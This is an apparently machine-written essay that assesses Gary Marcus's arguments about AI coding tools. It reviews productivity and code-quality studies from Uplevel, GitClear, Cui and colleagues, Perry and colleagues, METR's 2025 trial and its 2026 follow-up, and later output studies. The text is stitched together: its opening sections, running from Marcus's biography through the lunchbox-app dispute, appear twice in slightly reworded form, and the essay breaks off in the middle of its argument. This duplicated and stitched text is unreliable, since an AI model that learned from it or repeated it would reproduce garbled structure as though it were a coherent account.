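# Gary Marcus on AI coding tools: productivity, vibe coding and security

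## What Marcus argued before the METR trial

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. His early research examined how children learn grammatical rules, and in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that a theory of the mind needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks. He has programmed since he was eight and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He criticizes AI coding tools in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, which has over 123,000 subscribers.

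Those tools run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text and code to predict what comes next. Given the opening lines of a function, an LLM predicts a likely continuation, adds it to the text and predicts again. A coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot, the best-known early example, uses these predictions to suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A coding agent plans, edits files and runs commands by itself until it has finished a task, and the programmer may look only at the result.

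Vibe coding, in its original sense, means programming with AI tools without reading the code closely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term in a post on 2 February 2025 (O'Toole 2025). He said that he accepted every change, no longer read the "diffs" (displays of what has changed in the code) and pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem (Tsai 2025). Within weeks, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained that people were stretching the term to cover all programming with AI help. When Marcus writes about vibe coding, he mostly has amateurs in mind.

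### The tenfold claim, October 2024

In October 2024 Marcus published "Sorry, GenAI is NOT going to 10x computer programming". He wrote that people had been saying for 18 months that generative AI would make programmers ten times as productive. He cited four studies against this claim, summarizing each in about a sentence. All four concern tools from 2022 to early 2024, mostly code-completion assistants, which are now outdated. His summaries vary in accuracy.

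Two of the studies measured output. The "800 programmers" in his first example came from Uplevel, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?* compared 351 developers who had access to Copilot with 434 who did not, over the same months of 2023 and 2024, before and after Copilot arrived. The two groups completed about the same number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that colleagues normally review before accepting. Cycle time, the time a piece of work takes to complete, fell by 1.7 minutes. The bug rate rose by 41% for developers with Copilot. Uplevel knew who had access to the tool but not who used it, and it described its results as observational and "not causal".

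A tenfold gain in productivity would have been visible even though comparing developers by access to Copilot, rather than by use, dilutes any effect. If only one in ten of those with access had used it and become ten times as productive, the group's output would still have nearly doubled.

The other study of output had a much stronger design. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed three randomized controlled trials. (Marcus was citing an earlier version of the paper.) Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023, so the researchers could attribute differences in output to that access. Because some 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, the researchers estimated its effect on those who took it up because of the offer, roughly by dividing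 the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in uptake. Across 4,867 developers, they found a 26% rise in completed pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

Marcus gave the 26% as the gain for junior developers and wrote of "marginal gains" for senior ones. He misread the figure, which is the average for adopters of every rank. The split by seniority comes from Microsoft alone, where output rose by 21% to 40% among junior developers, depending on the measure, and by 7% to 16% among senior ones. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The mistake makes little difference to his case, since nothing in the paper comes near a tenfold gain. Even in the laboratory experiment that Cui and colleagues cite for comparison, developers with Copilot were only about 2.4 times as fast,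 finishing a single task in 58% less time.

For evidence on code quality, Marcus relied on a report from GitClear, another company that sells tools for analyzing code. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) classified 153 million changed lines of code written from 2020 to 2023. Over that period, "churn", the share of lines that programmers reverted or substantially revised within two weeks, rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. Copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 10.5%. Moved lines, usually a sign that someone is reorganizing old code for reuse, fell from 25% to 16.9%. Trends like these point to technical debt, the later cost of code that works now but is hard to understand, fix or extend. For example, if someone has pasted faulty code into five places, each copy has to be fixed.

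But Harding and Kloster did not know which lines an AI had written. Their main evidence that Copilot was responsible is a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot's spread, calculated from a handful of yearly values and rough assumptions about how widely programmers used it. Almost anything else that grew quickly in those years would correlate about as well. They got their headline projection, that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level, by asking an OpenAI model to extend the curve.

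Other evidence on quality from the period is mixed. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) reported a further rise in duplicated code, based on 211 million lines. GitHub, which sells Copilot, found in its own study that developers rated code written with the tool as slightly more readable and maintainable, and were 5% more likely to approve it. Cui and colleagues found that reviewers at Microsoft approved more of the adopters' work, while at Accenture the share of successful builds (attempts to compile the code) fell by about 17%. Uplevel's 41% covers bugs found during review, according to IT Brew's *Why AI coding assistants might not help devs much* (2024), so it does not measure how many reached users. Marcus wrote only of potential costs, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

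In the fourth study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues set 47 people short programming tasks and gave 33 of them an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model. One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. The assistant often joined the name directly onto the database command, which lets a malicious visitor enter database code instead of a name and have the database run it. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the text separately from the command. Of the participants with the assistant, 36% wrote code that was vulnerable to this attack, compared with 7% of those without it.

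Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code in four of the five tasks analyzed, yet on average they were more confident that their code was secure. The result is a warning about inexperienced users of a 2022 model, since 85% of the participants were students. Only 14 people worked without the assistant. After Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and security training, the overall difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and no single task's difference passed their stricter test for multiple comparisons.

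Marcus linked the four studies with a remark he remembered from the baseball statistician Bill James, that if an elephant has walked through the snow, there ought to be tracks. Had programmers become ten times as productive, even a crude measure would have shown it. The weaknesses of the individual studies therefore matter little to his argument. A badly matched control group could hide a 10% gain, but it could hardly hide a gain of 900%. He argues convincingly that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had not raised average output tenfold.

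In the Hacker News thread that kmdupree opened on *Sorry, GenAI is NOT going to 10x computer programming*, one experienced programmer reported speedups of between three and twenty times on some tasks, but thought tenfold "over everything" an overstatement because much of the work on a project is not coding. If writing code takes half the time on a project, a tool that made it instantaneous would only double the speed of the whole project. A tenfold gain overall would require the tool to take over at least nine tenths of the work.

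The title of the post is also a forecast, so Marcus needed an argument that went beyond evidence of what had already happened. Crediting the point to the AI researcher François Chollet, he wrote that "10x-ing requires deep conceptual understanding – exactly what GenAI lacks." He supported this from his own experience. A professor had once told Marcus that he coded an order of magnitude faster than his fellow students, and Marcus attributed most of that advantage to clarity about the task, the algorithms and the data structures.

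This explanation is the weaker half of the post. None of the four studies measured understanding, so it rests on Marcus's general view of LLMs. The tool also may not need to have the understanding itself. A programmer who has already worked out the design could hand over the typing, and perhaps the testing and searching, and how much time that saves would have to be measured. Marcus had no randomized trial of experienced programmers working on their own projects until July 2025, when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published one.

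He saw some use for the tools, and his advice was to "use it to type faster, not as a substitute for clear thinking". He also guessed that a good IDE (the program in which developers write and test code) was a bigger and cheaper improvement than generative AI, but he cited no data.

### The lunchbox app, March 2025

The following spring Marcus turned from professional programmers to people who cannot program at all. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times* and co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, had described building several small tools by typing requests to an AI. *Not a Coder?* (2025), the reprint in The Irish Times, lists a program that summarizes podcasts, a website that checks whether a piece of furniture will fit in his car, and an app called LunchBox Buddy, which identifies the food in a photo of the inside of a fridge and suggests what to pack for a child's school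 lunch. Roose wrote that an idea and a little patience were usually enough.

Marcus (2025) replied on 2 March in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, objecting first that the lunch app was nothing new. He quickly found Deep-food, a GitHub project that also takes a photo of a fridge and finds matching recipes, as well as finished apps that did the same. He argued that the AI had presumably trained on such code, so Roose had seen "regurgitation rather than generalization", meaning that the system was repeating what it had absorbed and showed no sign that it could solve unfamiliar problems. He compared the app with the AI-written versions of Tetris that circulate online, since Tetris is a standard exercise for beginners.

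The existence of Deep-food does not show that Roose's AI copied it. Marcus called the two programs "essentially identical in spirit", which compares their ideas, and he did not compare their code. The model had presumably seen similar code. Cui and colleagues note that Copilot, for example, learned from public code on GitHub. But a model that has seen a fridge app can still put together a new one from more general patterns, such as how a web page accepts a photo or how a program gets a list of objects from an image model. To establish copying, someone would have to find long matching passages in the two programs. Showing that the model could not generalize would require giving it a task with no close precedent and seeing it fail.

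Marcus did neither, but a narrower version of his objection still holds. A system would succeed at a familiar exercise whether it generalizes or only copies, so the lunch app is no evidence that it generalizes. Roose would have needed a less familiar example to show that.

How much that matters depends on what the software is for. "The art of coding generally lies in building something new," Marcus wrote, and for large commercial systems that may be right. Roose wanted help with a school lunch, and an unoriginal program serves that purpose as well as an original one. That May, Tom Blomfield, a partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, said in Michigan Public's *AI-enabled 'vibe coding' lets anyone write software* (2025) that he had vibe coded a recipe website of probably 30,000 lines. The site is much larger than a beginner's exercise, which makes it a somewhat harder case for Marcus,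 but recipe sites are common and Blomfield, unlike Roose, knows how to program.

Marcus's second objection was that a demonstration can be far from a finished product. He argued that the first 80% of a solution often comes quickly, while the last 20% can be very hard, and that developers of driverless cars had been stuck at that stage for decades. He thought Roose had made the same error in 2023 by acknowledging that chatbots make things up but underestimating how hard the problem would be to fix. This reasoning led Marcus to the first of two dated forecasts, that errors in AI-written code "will likely persist for decades", especially when the systems have to construct something genuinely novel.

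The forecast is hard to prove wrong, because human programmers have always made errors and Marcus named no error rate that would count against him. The comparison with cars is also weaker than it seems. A car has to get nearly everything right the first time, on a public road, while a programmer can run a program, read the error message and try again before anyone else uses it. Karpathy's routine of pasting errors back into the model relies on this. The last 20% also matters less for some tasks than others, since a bad lunch suggestion does almost no harm.

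Marcus made that last point himself in his third objection, which I take to be his best.

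## What Marcus argued before the METR trial

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In his early research he studied how children learn grammatical rules, and in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that a theory of the mind needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and he has programmed since he was eight. He criticizes AI coding tools in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, which has over 123,000 subscribers.

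Those tools run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text and code. An LLM produces output by predicting what comes next. Given the opening lines of a function, it predicts a likely continuation, adds that to the text and predicts again. A coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot, the best-known early example, suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A coding agent plans, edits files and runs commands by itself until it has finished a task, and the programmer may look only at the result.

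Vibe coding, in its original sense, means using such tools without reading the code closely. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term on 2 February 2025 in a post that O'Toole (2025) recorded in *Word*, a message to a linguistics mailing list. Tsai (2025) quotes Karpathy at greater length in *Vibe Coding*. Karpathy accepted every change, no longer read the "diffs" (displays of what has changed in the code) and pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. Within weeks the programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained that people were stretching the term to cover all programming with AI help. When Marcus writes about vibe coding, he mostly has amateurs in mind.

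### The tenfold claim, October 2024

In October 2024 Marcus published "Sorry, GenAI is NOT going to 10x computer programming". He wrote that people had been saying for 18 months that generative AI would make programmers ten times as productive, and he cited four studies against that claim, summarizing each in about a sentence. All four studies cover now-outdated tools from between 2022 and early 2024, mostly code-completion assistants. His summaries vary in accuracy.

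Two of the studies measured output. The "800 programmers" in his first example came from Uplevel, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?* compared 351 developers who had access to Copilot with 434 who did not, over the same months of 2023 and 2024, before and after Copilot arrived. The two groups completed about the same number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting). Cycle time, a measure of how long work takes to complete, fell by 1.7 minutes. The bug rate rose by 41% for developers with Copilot. Uplevel knew who had access to the tool but not who used it, and it described its results as observational and "not causal".

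Comparing developers by access to Copilot rather than by use dilutes any effect, but not enough to hide a tenfold one. If only one in ten of the developers with access had used Copilot, and those few had become ten times as productive, the group's output would still have nearly doubled.

The other study of output had a much stronger design. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed three randomized controlled trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. (Marcus was citing an earlier version of the paper.) Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Because about 30% to 40% of developers never tried it, the researchers estimated the effect on those who took it up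 because of the offer. They did this, roughly, by dividing the difference in output between developers with and without the offer by the difference in uptake. Across 4,867 developers, the estimated rise in completed pull requests per week was 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

Marcus misstated the result when he gave the 26% as the gain for junior developers and wrote of "marginal gains" for senior ones. The 26% is the average for adopters of every rank. The split by seniority comes from Microsoft alone, where output rose by 21% to 40% among junior developers, depending on the measure, and by 7% to 16% among senior ones, and the gap was not statistically significant. The mistake makes little difference to his case, since nothing in the paper comes near a tenfold gain. Even in the laboratory experiment that Cui and colleagues cite for comparison,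 developers with Copilot were only about 2.4 times as fast, finishing a single task in 58% less time.

On code quality, Marcus relied on *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), a report from GitClear, another company that sells tools for analyzing code. Harding and Kloster classified 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. Over that period, "churn", the share of lines that programmers reverted or substantially revised within two weeks, rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. Copied and pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 10.5%. Moved lines, usually a sign that someone is reorganizing old code for reuse, fell from 25% to 16.9%. Trends like these suggest growing technical debt, which is the extra work later caused by code that works now but is hard to understand, fix or extend. Copied code adds to this debt because programmers have to fix the same fault in every copy.

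But Harding and Kloster did not know which lines an AI had written. Their main evidence that Copilot was responsible was a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot's spread, based on a handful of yearly values and rough assumptions about how widely programmers used it. Almost anything else that grew quickly in those years would correlate with churn about as well. They got their headline projection, that churn would double by 2024 from its 2021 level, by asking an OpenAI model to extend the curve.

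Other evidence on quality from the period is mixed. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) reported a further rise in duplicated code, based on 211 million lines. GitHub, which sells Copilot, found in its own study that developers rated code written with the tool as slightly more readable and maintainable, and were 5% more likely to approve it. Cui and colleagues found that reviewers at Microsoft approved more of the adopters' work, while at Accenture the share of successful builds (attempts to compile the code) fell by about 17%. Uplevel's 41% figure covers bugs found during review, according to IT Brew's *Why AI coding assistants might not help devs much* (2024), so it is unclear how many reached users. Marcus wrote only of potential costs, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

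In the fourth study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues set 47 people short programming tasks and gave 33 of them an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model. One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. The assistant often put the name directly into the database command, which lets an attacker type database code in place of a name and have the database run it. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the name separately from the command. Of the participants with the assistant, 36% wrote code open to this attack, compared with 7% of those without it.

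Participants with the assistant did worse on security in four of the five tasks the researchers analyzed, and on average they were more confident that their code was secure. But 85% of the participants were students, so the result is a warning about inexperienced users of a 2022 model. Only 14 people worked without the assistant. After Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and security training, the overall difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and no single task's difference was significant once they corrected for multiple comparisons.

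Marcus tied the four studies together with a remark he remembered from the baseball statistician Bill James, that if an elephant has walked through the snow, there ought to be tracks. If programmers had become ten times as productive, even a crude measure would have picked it up. The weaknesses of the individual studies therefore do little damage to his argument, since a badly matched control group could hide a 10% gain but hardly one of 900%. His argument that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had not raised average output tenfold is convincing.

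Marcus's argument against a tenfold gain is weaker for particular tasks. In the Hacker News thread that kmdupree opened on *Sorry, GenAI is NOT going to 10x computer programming*, one experienced programmer reported speedups of between three and twenty times on some tasks, but thought tenfold "over everything" an overstatement because much of the work on a project is not coding. If writing code takes half the time on a project, a tool that made it instantaneous would only double the overall speed. A tenfold overall gain requires the tool to take over at least nine tenths of the work.

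The title of the post is also a forecast, and evidence about the past was not enough to support it. Marcus therefore added an argument that he credited to the AI researcher François Chollet. "10x-ing requires deep conceptual understanding – exactly what GenAI lacks," he wrote. He supported this with his own experience as a student, when a professor told him that he coded an order of magnitude faster than his classmates. Marcus attributed most of that advantage to clarity about the task, the algorithms and the data structures.

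The explanation is the weaker half of the post. None of the four studies measured understanding, so it rests on Marcus's general view of LLMs. It also isn't obvious that the tool needs to understand the program. A programmer who has already worked out the design could leave the typing to the tool, and perhaps the testing and searching too. How much time that saves has to be measured. Marcus had no randomized trial of experienced programmers working on their own projects until July 2025, when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published one.

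Marcus's advice on generative AI for coding was to "use it to type faster, not as a substitute for clear thinking". He also guessed that a good IDE (the program in which developers write and test code) was a bigger and cheaper improvement than generative AI, though he cited no data for that.

### The lunchbox app, March 2025

The following spring Marcus turned from professional programmers to people who cannot program at all. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times* and co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, had described building several small tools by typing requests to an AI. *Not a Coder?* (2025), the version printed in The Irish Times, includes a program that summarizes podcasts, a website that works out whether furniture will fit in his car, and LunchBox Buddy, an app that identifies the food in a photo of the inside of a fridge and suggests what to pack for a child's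 school lunch. Roose wrote that an idea and a little patience were usually enough.

Marcus (2025) replied on 2 March in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*. His first objection was that the lunch app was nothing new. He pointed to Deep-food, a GitHub project that also finds recipes from a photo of a fridge, and to a finished app that did the same. He argued that the AI had presumably trained on such code, so Roose had seen "regurgitation rather than generalization", meaning that the system had repeated what it had absorbed without showing that it could solve an unfamiliar problem. He compared the app to the AI-written versions of Tetris that people show off online, since Tetris is a standard exercise for beginners.

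The existence of Deep-food does not show that Roose's AI copied it. Marcus called the two programs "essentially identical in spirit", which is a comparison of ideas, and he did not compare their code. The model had presumably been trained on similar code, and Cui and colleagues note that Copilot, for one, learned from public code on GitHub. But a model trained on a fridge app's code can still put together a new app from more general patterns, such as how a web page accepts a photo or how a program requests a list of objects from an image model. Someone would have to find long matching passages in the two programs to establish copying, and would have to see the model fail at a task with no close precedent to establish that it could not generalize.

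Marcus did neither, but a narrower version of his objection holds. A system that only copies and one that generalizes would both succeed at a familiar exercise, so the lunch app doesn't show which kind Roose was using. He would have needed a less familiar example to distinguish them.

How much that matters depends on what the software is for. "The art of coding generally lies in building something new," Marcus wrote, and for large commercial systems that may be right. Roose wanted help with a school lunch, and an unoriginal program serves that purpose as well as an original one. Tom Blomfield, a partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, offered a somewhat harder case that May. In Michigan Public's *AI-enabled 'vibe coding' lets anyone write software* (2025), he described vibe coding a recipe website of probably 30,000 lines. That is much larger than a beginner's exercise, although recipe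 sites are common and Blomfield, unlike Roose, knows how to program.

Marcus's second objection was that a working demonstration can be far from a finished product. He argued that programmers often reach 80% of a solution with little effort and then struggle with the last 20%, as developers of driverless cars had for decades. He thought Roose had made the same error in 2023, when Roose acknowledged that chatbots make things up but underestimated how persistent the problem would be. On this basis, Marcus made the first of two forecasts with a timeframe, that errors in AI-written code "will likely persist for decades", especially when the systems have to construct something genuinely novel.

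Marcus's forecast is hard to prove wrong, because human programmers have always made errors and he named no error rate that would count against him. The comparison with cars is also looser than it looks. A car has to get nearly everything right the first time, on a public road, whereas a programmer can run a program, read the error message and try again before anyone else uses it. Karpathy's routine of pasting errors back into the model relies on this.

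His third objection has held up better. Marcus pointed out that debugging code is harder than writing it, and that maintaining it a year or a decade later is harder still. In the lunch app, the image system might misread what was in the fridge, or a recipe might call for something hard to find or for more of an ingredient than the fridge contained. Marcus asked how Roose, who by his own account had never written a line of code, would fix such problems. He accepted that they might not matter much in a lunch app, but said that mistakes in a program that writes emails automatically could do serious harm.

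Roose could ask the AI for repairs, but that did not always work even for Karpathy, an expert, who had to work around bugs that the model could not fix. The security experiment gives some support too, since Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits from the participants. Programmers who liked vibe coding saw much the same limits as Marcus. Willison wrote in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?* (2025) that it was fun and useful for prototypes but failed at producing maintainable code for real products. More than a year later, Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, still recommended it only for disposable software with a limited audience.

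Marcus had not ruled out that kind of use. He wrote that he could not imagine non-programmers getting such systems ready for "prime time", except perhaps in very narrow cases, and a lunch planner for one family is a very narrow case. So he and Roose disagreed less about LunchBox Buddy itself than the tone of the reply suggests. Much of the harsh tone came from a complaint about journalism. Marcus thought the *Times* should have made Roose consult experts, and that the article read like marketing for AI companies.

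He also feared that articles like it would discourage American children from learning to code, and that the country would lose its lead in software to China. As a precedent, he cited the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, as far as Marcus knew, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. His second forecast was that big projects would require software architects who know what they are doing "at least for another decade or two and probably more".

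Counting from March 2025, the forecast runs to 2035 at the earliest. It is easier to test than the one about errors, because a single large system that people built and kept running without a competent architect would be a counterexample. Marcus did not, however, define how big a "big" project is. Hinton's mistake supports the forecast only modestly, by showing that a confident prediction about automation can be far too early. That is a reason for caution about any date, including one two decades away.

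## The METR trial and later measurements of productivity

On 10 July 2025 METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial timed experienced programmers on their own work and found that AI tools made them slower. Marcus wrote about the result the same week. The studies he had cited in 2024 had instead counted developers' output or set people artificial exercises.

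### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they wanted or none. Those who used AI mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

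The design's main strength was that the tasks were fixed in advance. Cui and colleagues had counted pull requests, and developers can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR instead compared how long tasks took, using the developers' own forecasts to adjust for difficulty. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the adjustment reduced the difference from 34% in the raw averages to 19%.

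Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger cuts, of about 39% and 38% respectively.

The size of the slowdown is very uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers and the interval nearly reaches zero. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, since even the most favorable end of the interval, 102 minutes, is far from the 80 minutes they believed. In an August post about how it had presented the study, METR (2025) called people's poor estimates of speedup a "much more robust" takeaway than the slowdown. It kept the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was a real, measured effect.

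The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it is odd that having it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it when it was costing them time.
- They already knew their code very well. The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they had done before.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said that AI did worse in such settings.
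- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, for example that an odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

The researchers described this analysis as speculative, because the sample was too small to test so many explanations separately.

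Two participants later published their own accounts. One, the only active maintainer of a project with over a million lines of code, wrote that Cursor's agent didn't follow conventions evident in neighboring files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewording his requests. On the tasks without AI, he just sat down and coded. He also found that AI made some repetitive work more fun, which may help explain why slower work felt faster. The other said he kept important or daunting tasks out of the study because he did not want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects. If AI helps most with that kind of work, the trial missed some of its benefit.

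Some critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They accepted that much longer practice might help. They warned against generalizing to most developers or to future models, and Becker wrote in an online discussion, "We definitely do not claim that AI broadly slows down programmers!" They thought that AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

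### Marcus's post, July 2025

In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus (2025) called the study "shocking". Coding was the example he always gave of a positive use of generative AI, which he described as a "valuable autocomplete" for programmers. He wrote that "IF this is a general, replicable finding", it would be a serious blow to the technology's flagship use. He quoted METR's caveats that the developers were experienced and worked on large codebases they had often helped to build, and that the tools would probably help more in other settings. He also quoted METR's view that the result did not show a fundamental limitation, and added that METR was perhaps a bit more optimistic than he was about the pace of progress.

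Marcus did not give the confidence interval, so his readers could not tell how close the result came to no effect. But he mainly emphasized a more robust finding, the gap between what coders expected and what they got, which he called "cause for reevaluation". He wrote that people might be imagining gains they were not getting. He suggested as a possible explanation that debugging code you didn't write can be hard. That fits the developers' complaints, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

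A reply in the same online discussion, probably also by Becker, cited Marcus's post as an example of how nuanced the public reception had been. The praise seems fair, since the post quoted the study's main limits at length.

### METR's follow-up, February 2026

METR soon tested whether the finding would replicate. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who could use newer tools such as Claude Code. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The 100-minute task would now take 82 minutes in the first group and 96 in the second. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup, but the slowdown did not recur. (METR writes the first figure as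 −18%, meaning a change in time. Tsai describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, apparently by mistaking the fall for a rise.)

METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. If AI would save a developer a lot of time on two of his ten tasks and none on the rest, and he withholds those two, the trial will measure no time saved.

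METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about early 2025, and no experiment has produced a reliable figure to replace it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

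### Code written and software shipped

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from records of developers' output. These studies are much larger than METR's and cover newer tools, but they did not randomly assign AI use, and they mostly go back to counting output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

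Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's change in output after taking up AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use in April 2026. Two alternative methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Under all three estimates, they can attribute only part of the doubling in the company's output to AI.

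There is little sign that developers inflated the count, though a public target tempts people to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting up work would have shrunk it. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. This is weaker evidence about technical debt, since developers may keep code that is hard to maintain. The gain was 44% in repositories (project folders) created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits METR's suggestion that AI had struggled with large, mature projects.

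With the extra code, each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI accounted for it.

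He and colleagues studied one company with unlimited access to AI tools, and they regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms, using records up to March 2026 from Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of completed tasks recorded in the firms' project-tracking software rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

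Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms were completing bigger tasks, which could have explained the gap between code and completed tasks. They point to code review as the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. As in Uplevel's study, including people who don't use the tools dilutes the effect, but it does so for both code and completed tasks, so it doesn't explain the gap.

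In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the same gap through each stage of production. Using a sample of more than 100,000 people on GitHub, they matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

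| Measure | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers produce 17 times as many lines of code and 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program that people can install. The number of releases is the measure closest to what users receive.

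Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review and testing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With their estimates, doubling the input to a stage while human effort stays the same raises that stage's output by about 43%, and even unlimited input would raise it by only about 59%. The limit is not permanent, because agents are starting to take over some of the later stages too.

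The main weakness is that developers chose when to adopt the tools. Someone may start using an agent just as a busy project begins, which would make the agent look more productive than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to account for this by matching on recent activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

AI companies report some of the largest gains. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, a personal opinion that some of Kwa's colleagues dispute. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is questionable because lines of code have grown much faster than releases in the GitHub data.

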